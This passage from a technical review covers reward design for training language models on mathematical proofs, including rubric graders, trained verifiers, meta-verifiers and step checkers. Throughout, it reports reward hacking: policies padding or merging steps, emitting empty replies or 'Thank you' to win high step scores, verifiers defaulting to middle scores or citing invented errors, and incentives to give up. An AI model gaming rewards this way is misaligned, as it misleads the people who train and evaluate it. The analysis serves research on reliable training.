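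Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the scorer's training data and judged the results, so the rubric-trained policy might have learned to write solutions that Gemini rates highly without improving its derivations. To test for this, Mang and colleagues had people check 859 solutions with correct answers from the two policies. Gemini had accepted 9 of the 304 solutions that people found unsound, and 8 of those 9 came from the policy trained on answers. It had also rejected 93 of the 555 sound solutions, at about the same rate for both policies. On this evidence, Gemini's judging did not favor the rubric-trained policy, and such bias is unlikely to explain the large gain on AIME.

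### Why a high correlation can hide errors on single proofs

Luong and colleagues built their automatic grader on Gemini 2.5 Pro and gave it a reference solution and problem-specific guidelines. They tested it on IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems, by comparing the average scores it gave to 14 public models with the averages from human experts. The correlation was 0.96 on the basic half of the set and 0.93 on the advanced half. Across 170 internal systems, it was 0.87 on the advanced half.

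These are correlations between averages over 30 problems, so errors on individual proofs largely cancel. The human averages for the 14 models on the advanced half have a standard deviation of about 1.16 points out of 7. Suppose a grader's errors on single proofs were random and independent, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. That is a very poor grader, but the error in an average over 30 proofs would be only 2.5/√30, or 0.46 points. The expected correlation would be about

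$$\frac{1.16}{\sqrt{1.16^2 + 0.46^2}} \approx 0.93$$

The real grader may be much more accurate than this, but a correlation of 0.93 cannot show that it is. Averages are enough for a leaderboard, but in training the reward is applied to each proof separately, so each large grading error pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

Luong and colleagues also tested how well models grade single proofs without a reference solution or guidelines. The models had to sort 1,000 proofs into four roughly equal groups, from incorrect to correct. The best model, o3, chose the right group 54.0% of the time. The lack of a reference solution and guidelines made the task harder, so judging proofs one at a time doesn't fully explain the low score. Luong and colleagues recommend human checks wherever an individual grade matters.

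Even a correlation over single proofs can mislead, because a grader that is consistently too generous can still correlate well with human scores. The unaided grader that Mahdavi and colleagues tested had a correlation of 0.66, but only 32% of its scores were within a point of the human score. Giving every proof the most common grade would have put 56% within a point.

Overall pass rates hide errors in a similar way. Gonzalez and colleagues had experts mark more than 1,300 proofs and tested seven models as judges. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs, and DeepSeek-V3 came closest of the seven to that rate, passing 72.2%. But it passed 39.6% of the flawed proofs and failed 12.3% of the sound ones. At those rates, it would pass 128 flawed proofs and reject 83 sound ones per 1,000 proofs, so the errors mostly cancel out in the total. GPT-5.2 Pro, which Gonzalez and colleagues consider the strongest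 of the seven, still passed 38.0% of the flawed proofs. Newer models may do better, though the recent ones that Kong and colleagues tested were also lenient.

GRPO uses only the differences in reward within a group of attempts at the same problem, so the most useful measure of a grader is whether it ranks those attempts correctly. Ma and colleagues tested this by having o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems. Different graders then picked the best proof for each problem, and human experts scored the picks. ProofGrader's picks averaged 4.14 out of 7, while those of a grader that only labelled proofs correct or incorrect averaged 2.48. Perfect selection would have averaged 4.62. A correct-or-incorrect label cannot separate a proof worth 5 from one worth 7, so finer scores help even if they are imperfect. The test did not involve training, so it does not show whether ProofGrader would stay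 accurate when a policy learns to exploit its mistakes.

### Proofs that graders misjudge

Ma and colleagues read 50 proofs that ProofGrader's runs had scored very differently from the experts. ProofGrader often gave too much credit to proofs whose layout matched the rubric, with the expected lemmas and a final conclusion, even if the central claim was false. It also treated fatal gaps as omissions. One such proof, by DeepSeek-R1, relied on the false claim that a function was never negative, so the rest of the argument failed. ProofGrader treated the claim as true but poorly justified and gave partial credit.

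Elaborate frameworks caused similar grading errors. Gemini built one proof around a "height function". The argument required that the paths in its construction not cross, but Gemini never checked this. ProofGrader rewarded the overall structure without checking it either. For steps like this, a rubric can require the grader to state the condition and quote the line where the proof establishes it.

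ProofGrader also gave too little credit about as often as too much. Some models try a wrong approach, abandon it and then write a correct proof. Human markers judge the final argument, but ProofGrader sometimes counted the abandoned errors and gave almost no points. Using these scores as a reward would discourage a policy from correcting itself. In other cases, ProofGrader penalized one mistake twice, or treated a mislabelled point in a geometry proof as invalidating everything that followed. The rubric prompt is meant to prevent double penalties by limiting the grader to the largest deduction, but a proof can still lose points on several lines for a single mistake.

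A grader may also favor proofs by its own model family. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, Gemini over-scored Gemini's proofs by 1.42 points on average and slightly under-scored o3's. But o3 and DeepSeek-R1 also over-scored Gemini's proofs, so something about those proofs may have misled all three graders. Gonzalez and colleagues found almost no family preference after adjusting for proof quality.

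Grading errors differed widely between subjects. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick graded proofs 0.36 too high on a scale from 0 to 1, and Qwen 2.5 Max graded them 0.30 too high. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 graded about 0.15 too low, apparently because they penalized routine steps that experts accept without explanation. Combinatorics was also among the subjects where the models' own proofs failed most often. If a lenient judge gave the rewards there, many flawed proofs would score as well as valid ones, and training would do little to correct the policy's frequent errors.

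## Training a verifier and using it as the reward

The rubrics in the last section came from known solutions, but unsolved problems have none, and few training sets include a reliable reference proof for every problem. A mathematician can find a mistake in a proof without a reference proof, so Shao and colleagues trained a verifier to do the same and used its scores to reward a policy. The resulting model, DeepSeekMath-V2, came out in November 2025, and later systems have borrowed much of its design.

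### Learning to score a proof

Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. They prioritized olympiads, team selection tests and recent problems that explicitly ask for a proof. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote the proofs. Its first drafts were short and full of errors, so the researchers prompted it to revise them over several rounds.

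Mathematicians then scored a random sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a generally sound proof with minor errors or omitted details got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or a serious gap got 0. The same criteria apply to every problem, so nobody has to write a rubric for each one. Under these criteria, a proof that cites a result from a paper without proving it cannot get full marks. This rule guards against the invented citations that the First Proof referees found, but it would be too strict for research mathematics, where proofs routinely rely on published theorems.

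The verifier reads a problem and a proof, writes an analysis of any errors, and ends with a score s′. If the expert's score was s, the verifier's reward is

$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

The reward is 0 if the output does not follow the required format. A verifier that gives 0.5 to a proof the expert scored 0 receives half the reward.

Under this formula, a verifier can earn a fairly high reward by always giving the middle score. If the three expert scores are equally common, answering 0.5 every time earns 2/3 on average, while answering 0 or 1 every time earns 1/2. *V_1* (2026), which trains one model both to write solutions and to judge them, reports that without a threshold in the reward to prevent this, the verifier learned to give every solution a middle score.

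### Checking that the reported errors exist

The more serious loophole is that the score reward doesn't depend on the verifier's analysis. For example, the flawed proof about four positive numbers from the last section wrongly concludes in its second step that their product is at most 16, so an expert would give it 0. A verifier could also give it 0 but claim an error in the first step, which correctly uses a standard inequality. The verifier would still earn full reward.

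Existing models often reject a proof for the wrong reason. Kong and colleagues had experts mark where each invalid proof in their collection failed. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but the share it rejected with an explanation that agreed with the experts' was only 55.1%. Across eleven models, the average gap between the two rates was 12.3 percentage points. If the policy uses a wrong explanation to revise its proof, it can rewrite a correct step and leave the real mistake in place.

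Shao and colleagues addressed this with a second model, which they call a meta-verifier. Experts scored a set of the verifier's analyses according to whether the reported errors existed and justified the score. The meta-verifier learned to reproduce those judgments, and its rating became a third factor in the verifier's reward:

$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

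Because the factors multiply, a correct score supported only by an invented error should now receive no reward. The meta-verifier's task is also easier than the verifier's. In the example, it only has to check the one inequality that the verifier flagged, while the verifier had to search the whole proof.

The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier that rated the quality had also supplied the reward, so part of the gain may come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier accepts.

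Kong and colleagues tested the same idea with a better-informed judge, a meta-verifier that was given the experts' annotations. It agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time. A 35-billion-parameter model trained on verdicts alone rejected 67.3% of invalid proofs, while a copy trained on verdicts and explanations rejected 72.1%, with almost no difference on valid proofs. The test contained only 94 proofs, so the gain was fewer than five proofs. Rewarding sound explanations did not make the verdicts worse in either project, and it may have improved them slightly.

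### Rewarding the proof and the self-assessment

The policy starts as a copy of the verifier. It writes a proof and then an assessment of that proof in the verifier's format. Shao and colleagues added the second part because a model asked to do both tended to call its proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The policy's reward is

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot (0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z), \qquad R_Z = R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

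R_Y is the verifier's score for the proof. R_Z is a rating of the policy's explanation multiplied by how close the policy's own score is to the verifier's. The table assumes that the explanation is sound whenever the two scores match.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Policy's score for its own proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (sound) | 1 | 0.76 + 0.24 = 1 |
| 1 (sound) | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 (minor errors) | 0.5 | 0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62 |
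| 0 (worthless) | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 (worthless) | 1 | 0 |

A policy that writes a worthless proof earns more reward if it admits this, so training still has something to reinforce when every attempt at a problem fails. Suppose that all 16 proofs in a group are worthless and the policy admits it in four of them, earning 0.24 for each. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so each honest attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each false claim gets −0.58. The advantages would be the same if each honest attempt had earned 1.

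The reward for honesty depends on the verifier's assessment, which may be wrong. If the policy detects a flaw that the verifier misses, it receives 0.76 for reporting the flaw and 1 for calling the proof sound, so training favors repeating the verifier's mistake.

The formula could also encourage the policy to give up. Suppose the policy cannot find the errors in its failed attempts. If it tries a problem and claims success, its average reward equals its chance of success. If it deliberately writes a worthless proof and says so, it always gets 0.24. Giving up therefore gets a higher average reward on any problem it would solve less than 24% of the time. A policy that can find its own errors has no such incentive, because a failed attempt still gets 0.24 and a successful one gets at least 0.76.

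Shao and colleagues report no collapse of this sort, but *V_1* describes a related one. Its generator could start writing empty solutions, because the verifier got a high reward for marking them wrong and the two shared a model. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) largely copied the DeepSeek reward to train NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, but changed the weights to 1 and 0, so the policy gets no reward for reporting that it failed.

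### Labelling new proofs without experts

As the policy improves, its mistakes become harder to find, and the verifier needs new training examples that contain them. Experts could label these proofs, but the work becomes slower as the errors become more subtle. Shao and colleagues replaced the experts with a procedure that uses three settings, n, m and k:

1. The verifier reads each proof n times.
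2. For every reading that reports an error, the meta-verifier assesses the report m times. The report stands if a majority of these assessments confirm it.
3. The procedure looks at the readings that gave the lowest score. If at least k of them stand, the proof gets that score as its label.
4. If no reported error stands, the proof gets a label of 1. In the remaining cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

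Suppose n is 8 and k is 2, and a proof receives five scores of 1, one of 0.5 and two of 0. If the meta-verifier confirms both reports that scored the proof 0, the label is 0, even though most readings found nothing wrong. If it confirms only one, the proof gets no automatic label.

This procedure supplied all the new labels in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues say checks found good agreement with experts, but give no figure. The procedure is least reliable when every reading of a proof misses an error. The proof then gets a label of 1, and the next verifier learns to accept the error.

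### What repeated readings can miss

Repeated reading works well if each reading has an independent chance of finding the flaw. If that chance is 0.3, the probability that n readings all miss it is

$$P(\text{missed}) = (1 - 0.3)^n$$

If each reading independently has a 30% chance of catching a flaw, the chance that all of them miss it is about 6% for eight readings and about one in eight billion for 64. If instead the verifier can never detect one flaw in ten and catches each of the others a third of the time, a single reading still finds 30% of flaws on average, but further readings help much less.

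| Readings | Flaws missed if the chance is always 0.3 | Flaws missed if one in ten is invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 8 | 5.8% | 13.5% |
| 64 | Almost none | 10% |

The results of Kong and colleagues look much more like the last column. A single reading by their final verifier rejected 77.0% of invalid proofs. If each reading independently had that chance of rejecting any invalid proof, eight readings would all accept an invalid proof about once in 130,000 cases. In fact, requiring all eight to approve raised the rejection rate only to 85.0%, so 15% of invalid proofs still passed. Similarly, one reading accepted 81.4% of valid proofs, and eight independent readings would all accept only 19%, but 79.4% passed. The verdict depends mostly on the proof, so another reading usually gives the same result.

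Checking a proof with a second model helps more than having the first model read it again, if the two models make different mistakes. Moshkov and colleagues tested this on 300 proofs, using three versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra as verifiers: the general model, one trained on written examples of proofs and proof checking, and one trained by reinforcement learning. Each version read every proof eight times. A jury of three models from other developers (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) decided which proofs were correct.

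| Verifier and rule | Invalid proofs accepted | Valid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| General model, all 8 readings approve | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Reinforcement-trained model, all 8 approve | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| Example-trained model, all 8 approve | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Both specialists, all 16 approve | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| Both specialists, at least 14 of 16 approve | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| Both specialists, at least 12 of 16 approve | 25.4% | 30.9% |

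The example-trained model accepted eight invalid proofs. Of those eight, the reinforcement-trained model rejected six and the general model rejected two. The reinforcement-trained model was therefore the better second check on proofs that the example-trained model had accepted.

Both specialists accepted two proofs that the jury did not consider fully correct. One had only a minor formal defect. The other used an invalid symmetry argument to reach a false conclusion, which an explicit counterexample refutes. All 24 readings of this second proof, including those by the general model, gave it full marks.

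Models from different developers can also make the same mistake. Moshkov and colleagues entered their system in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, where official graders gave it 30 points out of 42. Its own verifier and the outside jury had each estimated about 32. The whole difference came from two problems on which both gave too much credit to proofs that earned only one point each. Since this jury also decided which of the 300 proofs were correct, the 1.1% in the table excludes any errors the jury also missed.

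Moshkov and colleagues used the strictest rule to decide when to stop searching for a proof. This makes sense because accepting an invalid proof ends the search, while rejecting a valid one only delays it. But in training, a rejected valid proof gets the same reward as nonsense. The general model scores 46 points and the strict panel 18 on the measure of signal strength in Gupta and Joshi's survey, which is valid proofs accepted minus invalid ones accepted.

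This does not make the general model the better reward. When valid proofs are rare, GRPO's division by the standard deviation can cancel or reverse the difference. The measure also treats errors as random, but a policy may learn to produce the invalid proofs that a lenient verifier accepts. More readings by the same verifier will not reveal this weakness, but a trainer can look for it by having a mathematician read a sample of the proofs that pass every reading.

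### A verifier trained on machine labels

DeepSeekMath-V2 needed experts to score both proofs and analyses before automatic labelling could begin. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used much less expert time in *Proof-RM*. They began with competition problems and human proofs, then had several models rephrase the proofs, write new ones, or fill in key steps that the researchers had removed. Filling in missing steps produced subtle errors that resembled human mistakes.

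Three models gave a total of five verdicts on each proof, and Yang and colleagues kept only proofs with unanimous verdicts. They grouped these by problem source, writing method and the model that wrote the proof. People checked growing samples from each group, and the researchers discarded the group if agreement fell below 75% at the first stage, 80% at the second or 90% at the third. The final training set contained 20,904 proofs from 28 groups and took about 100 hours to produce. Yang and colleagues estimate that checking every proof by hand would have taken more than ten times as long.

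They then trained verifiers of three sizes to decide whether a proof is correct, and tested them on two sets of proofs. Experts had labelled the first set. The second came from *The Open Proof Corpus*, whose proofs were produced by a different process.

| Verifier size | Test set, before training | Test set, after training | Open Proof Corpus, before | Open Proof Corpus, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
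| 8 billion parameters | 71.6% | 76.8% | 70.8% | 75.7% |
| 14 billion | 71.9% | 79.0% | 69.4% | 77.4% |
| 32 billion | 72.5% | 82.4% | 70.2% | 81.3% |

On the second test, the largest verifier came close to OpenAI's o3, at 83.1%. It therefore learned something that carries over to unfamiliar proofs, even though most of its training labels were machine-made. But a filter that requires five matching verdicts removes many of the proofs that are hardest to judge, and it keeps any invalid proof that all three models wrongly accept. The samples can expose a bad group but cannot correct individual labels, and a group could pass with up to a tenth of its labels wrong.

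The verifier can also still earn reward when it invents an error, because the reward depends only on its verdict. Yang and colleagues found that long training made the analyses incoherent, since a guess or a repetitive argument could still end in the right verdict. They added another model that checks for repetition, irrelevant text and hasty conclusions, and cancels the reward when it finds them. It flagged between 0.6% and 2% of outputs in one stretch of training. They instructed it to ignore the mathematics, so a fluent account of a nonexistent error, along with the right verdict, would still earn full reward.

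Yang and colleagues tested the small verifier by having it choose among 48 proofs for each of 18 competition problems. It chose better than its untrained version and matched or beat some larger commercial models. The researchers did not use it to train a policy, which would be a harder test because the policy would keep changing the proofs the verifier has to judge.

### DeepSeekMath-V2's results, by grader

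DeepSeekMath-V2 trained a policy with a trained verifier as the reward, but its own verifier graded some of the reported results, while mathematicians graded the others by reading the final proofs.

| Test | Result | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| 91 unpublished problems at the level of a Chinese national contest | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subjects | Its own verifier |
| Olympiad shortlist, 2024 | Scores rose as the policy revised its proofs | Its own verifier |
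| International Mathematical Olympiad, 2025 | 5 of 6 problems, 83.3% | Experts |
| China Mathematical Olympiad, 2024 | 4 of 6 problems and part of another, 73.8% | Experts |
| Putnam, 2024 | 118 of 120 points | Experts |
| IMO-ProofBench | 99.0% on the basic half, 61.9% on the advanced half | Experts |

The first two results are weak evidence of valid proofs, because training had rewarded the policy for satisfying an earlier version of the same verifier. The comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini is especially doubtful, since neither model had been trained against that verifier. The expert results are much stronger evidence. The best human contestant on the Putnam scored 90.

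The contest scores also depended on a large search. For each problem, the system wrote 64 proofs and read each one 64 times. It then paired the 64 best proofs with criticisms and revised them, for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passed all 64 readings. Every problem the experts considered fully solved had a proof that passed all 64. This is encouraging, but the evidence covers only 20 problems, and the readings that Moshkov and colleagues collected show that unanimous approval can be wrong.

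*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the source of the IMO-ProofBench scores above, also reports scores from another DeepSeek model that regraded the same proofs. Its advanced score was 57.7%, about four points below the experts' figure. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) recommends treating a gap between automatic and human scores as a possible sign of reward hacking. A small gap suggests that the two agree on average, but they may still differ on individual proofs.

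### Newer systems and current scores

In one of the most detailed accounts of a later system, Moshkov and colleagues trained on 9,597 problems that Nemotron 3 Ultra had solved in one, two or three of four attempts, as judged by a DeepSeek model. This selection ensures that most groups of attempts contain both good and bad proofs. They compared the general model with the reinforcement-trained one on 30 olympiad-level problems, with each model writing, checking and revising its own proofs. An outside jury gave the general model 162 of 210 points and the trained one 180. The gain could come from better proof writing, better checking or both.

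*QED-Nano* used a different method because DeepSeek had not released its training data or reward functions. It first trained a 4-billion-parameter model to imitate 7,500 proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2, including incorrect ones, and then used rubric scores as the reward. The model reached 40% on IMO-ProofBench, and 57% when allowed up to two million tokens per problem. A small team can thus benefit indirectly from a trained verifier by training its own model to imitate one that someone else trained with a verifier.

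The best contest scores are now higher than any of these. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that dots-note-3.0 scored 42 out of 42 on the 2026 olympiad. In the *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026), Claude Fable 5 also solved all six problems. A different frontier model audited each proof, and three past olympiad medalists reviewed the audits. Scores are lower on university-level proofs. GPT-5.5 scored 64.5% on the undergraduate problems of Kong and colleagues and 48.9% on their doctoral-exam problems, although these scores come from the verifier that passed 15% of invalid proofs.

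A contest score alone is not enough to determine how much the training reward contributed. In the AutoFyn test, the score of another model, GLM 5.2, rose from 20.7 to 32.0 points when the researchers changed only the software that organized its work. To find out whether a verifier reward improves a policy, a trainer should compare versions trained with different rewards, give each the same search budget, and have people grade the proofs.

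## Checking proofs step by step

By scoring each step separately, a step checker lets training discourage a false step without discouraging the sound ones. Here is a five-step proof that p² − 1 is divisible by 24 for every prime p greater than 3:

1. p² − 1 = (p − 1)(p + 1).
2. Since p is odd, both factors are even.
3. A product of two even numbers is always divisible by 8, so p² − 1 is.
4. One of the consecutive numbers p − 1, p and p + 1 is divisible by 3, and it is not p, so p² − 1 is divisible by 3.
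5. Since 8 and 3 have no common factor, p² − 1 is divisible by 24.

Step 3 is false, and 2 × 6 = 12 is a counterexample. The author could repair it by adding that p − 1 and p + 1 are consecutive even numbers, so one of them is divisible by 4. The other four steps are sound if step 5 is allowed to rely on step 3.

### The first comparisons

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared feedback on answers with feedback on reasoning, using school word problems. Annotators marked the first major mistake in each solution, meaning a step that is wrong or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. Both kinds of feedback led to similar numbers of wrong answers. But among solutions with right answers, 12.4% contained a mistake when the model was trained only on whether its answers were right, compared with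 3.8% when the model imitated human solutions and then learned from step labels.

The lowest figure, 3.4%, came from a model that also began by imitating human solutions but used a reward model trained only on final answers. That reward model agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the answers it was trained to predict. This is likely because a false step in school arithmetic usually makes the answer wrong, so learning to predict wrong answers involves learning to detect false steps. Uesato and colleagues warn that the effect may depend on the dataset. The difference between 3.4% and 3.8% means little because each figure comes from only 200 solutions.

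Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected human labels on a much larger scale: about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to competition problems, released as PRM800K. They trained a step checker on these labels and used it to choose the best of 100 solutions to questions from recent exams. The chosen solution had the right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a checker trained on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote. They did not train a policy on the checker's scores. They also judged each chosen solution by its final answer, so the result does not show how many of the derivations were valid.

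### Cutting and labelling the steps

The easiest way to split a solution into steps is to have the policy mark them, but then the policy also controls how many steps the checker counts. Lightman and colleagues trained their model to start each step on a new line. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also describes methods that merge neighboring steps or use the model's confidence to decide where to split.

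Human labels are expensive, so many projects use sampled continuations instead. A model continues the solution many times from a given step, and the step's label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. This measures how promising a step is, not whether it is valid. Step 3 above would get a high label, because its conclusion is true and the rest of the proof is easy. The method also needs an answer to match, so it does not suit problems that begin "prove that".

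A stronger model can label the steps directly. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) had a model check every solution 16 times and took a majority vote on each step. The votes matched the researchers' own labels on 89% of 788 steps, compared with 76% for a single check. Showing the model the right answer produced slightly worse training data than voting did. The model tended to approve flawed steps when the final answer was right and reject sound ones when it was wrong, which gives the step labels the same fault as answer-matching.

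Formal tools can label proof steps without relying on a model to judge them. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used Z3, a program that checks logical formulas, to label individual steps of logic problems. Ordinary proofs are harder to label this way because someone must first match each sentence to a formal statement.

### Turning step scores into a reward

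Suppose a checker gives each valid step a score of 1 and each false step −1. The proof's score can then be the sum of the step scores, the lowest step score, or the sum up to and including the first error. The table shows the score under each rule for the proof about p² − 1 and three variations of it.

| Text | Sum | Minimum | Sum up to first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired proof, five valid steps | 5 | 1 | 5 |
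| Original proof, step 3 false | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Original proof with five needless true steps added at the start | 8 | −1 | 6 |
| Steps 1 and 2 only | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Under both sums, the padded false proof scores higher than the valid one. Using the minimum prevents this, but a text that stops after two steps then gets full marks.

The rule also affects how much credit each step receives. Reinforcement learning usually credits a step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps. The false step 3 therefore gets −1 + 1 + 1 = 1 before any comparison with other attempts. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, replaced this sum with the minimum. Under their rule, step 3, the worst step, gets −1, steps 1 and 2 also get −1 because they led to it, and steps 4 and 5 get 0.

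Training on the sum of the step scores collapsed after 25 updates. The checker scored planning steps higher than solving steps, so the policy could get a higher reward by planning without solving the problem. By update 80, its average score on five tests had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. Training on the minimum instead raised the average to 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for an answer reward, and matched the answer reward's accuracy on one test in about 30% as many updates. But it only delayed reward hacking, which appeared at update 270.

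Adding answer rewards for a tenth of the problems prevented that collapse and raised the average to 53.3%. Nearly all of the gain came from one test, and the average over the other four rose by less than a point. These scores count right answers, so they are weak evidence about whether the derivations are valid.

Lightman and colleagues used a fourth rule, which scores a proof by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct. This tends to give longer proofs lower scores. If the checker gives every step a 98% probability of being correct, a five-step proof scores 0.90 and a 40-step proof scores 0.45. A policy rewarded this way could improve its score by leaving out steps or merging them.

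### Padding and omission

Rahman and colleagues saw policies do both. One of their rewards combined the share of steps marked correct with the checker's verdict on the whole solution:

$$r = 0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y$$

Here k of the n steps pass, and y is 1 if the checker accepts the solution and 0 otherwise. The flawed proof about p² − 1 would get 0.32 if rejected, and adding five needless true steps would raise this to 0.36. In training, the policy learned to split simple sums into several steps, and its solution to one problem grew from 19 steps to 39 between updates 80 and 270. This reward did worst of the four compared.

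Another of their rewards divided each step's score by the number of steps, and the policy learned to put its entire solution into a single step. Cheng and colleagues also got single-step solutions when they subtracted an average reward per step, which penalized longer solutions. Their policy also learned to write only "Thank you" or nothing at all. The checker scored each step using only the text up to that point, whether or not any mathematics followed, so it gave these empty replies high scores.

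A third label can reduce the reward for padding. *VersaPRM* (2025) separates steps that make decisive progress from a middle group, which includes steps that make only some progress and steps that are correct but unnecessary, such as repeating a fact from the problem. If the middle group scores 0, the five needless steps in the table add nothing to the total. The checker still has to recognize them, which can be difficult before it has seen how the proof ends.

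### Labels from Lean

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues' answer-trained model got no better at checking proofs, but they trained a successful verifier on labels from Lean. To produce the labels, a language model, usually Claude Sonnet 5, writes a proof in one pass and pairs each sentence with a formal Lean step. It gets no feedback from Lean, so it cannot repair its mistakes. Lean checks the formal steps. Sentences before the first failure count as correct, and the failing sentence and all later ones count as incorrect. Lean can also reject a step because of its syntax, so a second model reads the error message, tries one repair and classifies the failure.

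This produced 10,634 proofs with about 152,000 labelled steps. The verifier learns from the ordinary sentences alone and does not need Lean afterwards. It labels every step and gives an overall verdict. For a proof that contains an error, its reward is

$$r = 0.7\,R_c R_i + 0.3\,V$$

R_c is the share of correct steps that the verifier labels correct, R_i is the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect, and V is 1 if its verdict is right and 0 otherwise. For a valid proof, the product R_cR_i becomes 1 if the verifier approves every step and 0 otherwise.

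In one six-step proof, step 5 makes an unjustified claim, so steps 5 and 6 count as incorrect. A verifier that flags only step 6 has R_c = 1 and R_i = 1/2, and its verdict is right, so r = 0.35 + 0.3 = 0.65. Calling every step incorrect would score 0.3, and calling every step correct would score 0. The formula discourages giving every step the same label, but 0.65 is generous for a verifier that missed the first error.

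The researchers trained a third copy of Qwen3-4B on PRM800K, for the same number of updates as the answer-trained and Lean-trained copies compared earlier. The tests use different measures, so scores in different rows can't be compared.

| Test | Untrained | Answer reward | PRM800K | Lean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own test, every step label right | 48.2 | 48.3 | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Hard2Verify | 37.1 | 33.6 | 63.1 | 72.8 |
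| ProcessBench | 74.3 | 71.2 | 83.0 | 74.9 |
| PRMBench | 42.5 | 41.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 |
| IMO-GradingBench | 53.8 | 52.4 | 57.0 | 66.4 |

The Lean labels gave the best result on every test except ProcessBench, whose short solutions resemble those in PRM800K. The researchers did not label the same proofs by another method, so part of the improvement may come from training on proofs instead of short solutions. The Lean-trained verifier's score of 66.4 on IMO-GradingBench is still modest, since a verifier that always gave the same verdict would score 50 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 85.4 without special training. When the Lean-trained verifier chose among 16 olympiad proofs, it picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice.

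Lean's approvals were more reliable than its rejections. In a blind audit before the final filtering, Claude Opus 5 disputed only 1 of 52 proofs labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of 47 labelled incorrect. The researchers removed the failure types that mostly reflected formal details, but in the two largest types they kept, Opus still judged 13 of 30 flagged steps sound. Opus may have missed some errors, but the researchers think many of these steps were correct.

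One of the benchmark's printed examples seems to have a misplaced label. The task is to find four numbers whose product is a fourth power, among 1,985 distinct numbers whose prime factors are all below 26. Step 5 pairs numbers whose product is a square and correctly proves how many such pairs exist, but it is labeled "incorrect". The gap is in step 6, which assumes that every pair gives a different square root, but 1 × 36 and 4 × 9 both give 6. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol first objected at step 6, and the benchmark counts both as wrong.

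### Splitting a proof into separate claims

A checker may lack the context to judge a proof one line at a time, but it may lose track of what has been proved if it reads a long proof all at once. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides a proof by its logical structure. A language model rewrites the proof as modules, each with premises, a conclusion and a proof in ordinary language. Modules may use each other's conclusions, but not circularly. A checker reads each module with only the premises and statements that the module relies on. A final model call decides which reported errors matter.

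In one olympiad solution, a proposition shows that a set cannot contain both d and −d. A later lemma relies on this as though it meant that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the proposition but not the lemma's assumption. The checker found the error because the module placed the proposition next to the argument that misused it.

On Hard2Verify, the method found roughly 90% of the false steps after eight runs, about as many as a model reading the whole proof, and raised 28% fewer false alarms. Checking the original steps one at a time did worse, whether or not the checker also saw the full solution. On 16 submissions from the second First Proof batch, one run found 66% of the errors that referees had reported, compared with 54% for whole-proof reading, with almost equal precision. The difference is only about three of 24 errors. On 100 research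 papers with known errors, both methods missed roughly 40% of the errors even after eight runs.

Rewriting a proof into modules can introduce a mistake or fill a gap without showing that it was there, so a model compares the new version with the original and corrects differences. Barkallah and colleagues suggest training models to write proofs in modules from the start, which would make the rewriting unnecessary. They have not tested this or used the checking method as a training reward.

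In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026) trained a policy to write checkable steps for logic puzzles. For each step, the policy writes an explanation and a short formal record of the conclusion, the rule used and the earlier statements the conclusion depends on. A prover checks whether the conclusion follows from those statements.

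| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| Right answer, every step verified | 1.0 |
| Right answer, at least one step not verified | 0.3 |
| Wrong answer in the required format | 0.1 |
| Anything else | 0 |

Qwen2.5-7B was trained on 769 puzzles. With an answer reward, 91.3% of its answers on the hard test puzzles were right, but only 22.0% of its solutions had both a right answer and sound reasoning, as judged by another language model. With the step reward, these figures were 93.0% and 76.1%. When the model had to write complete Lean proofs instead, only 33.1% of solutions had sound reasoning, because a model of this size rarely wrote Lean code that passed.

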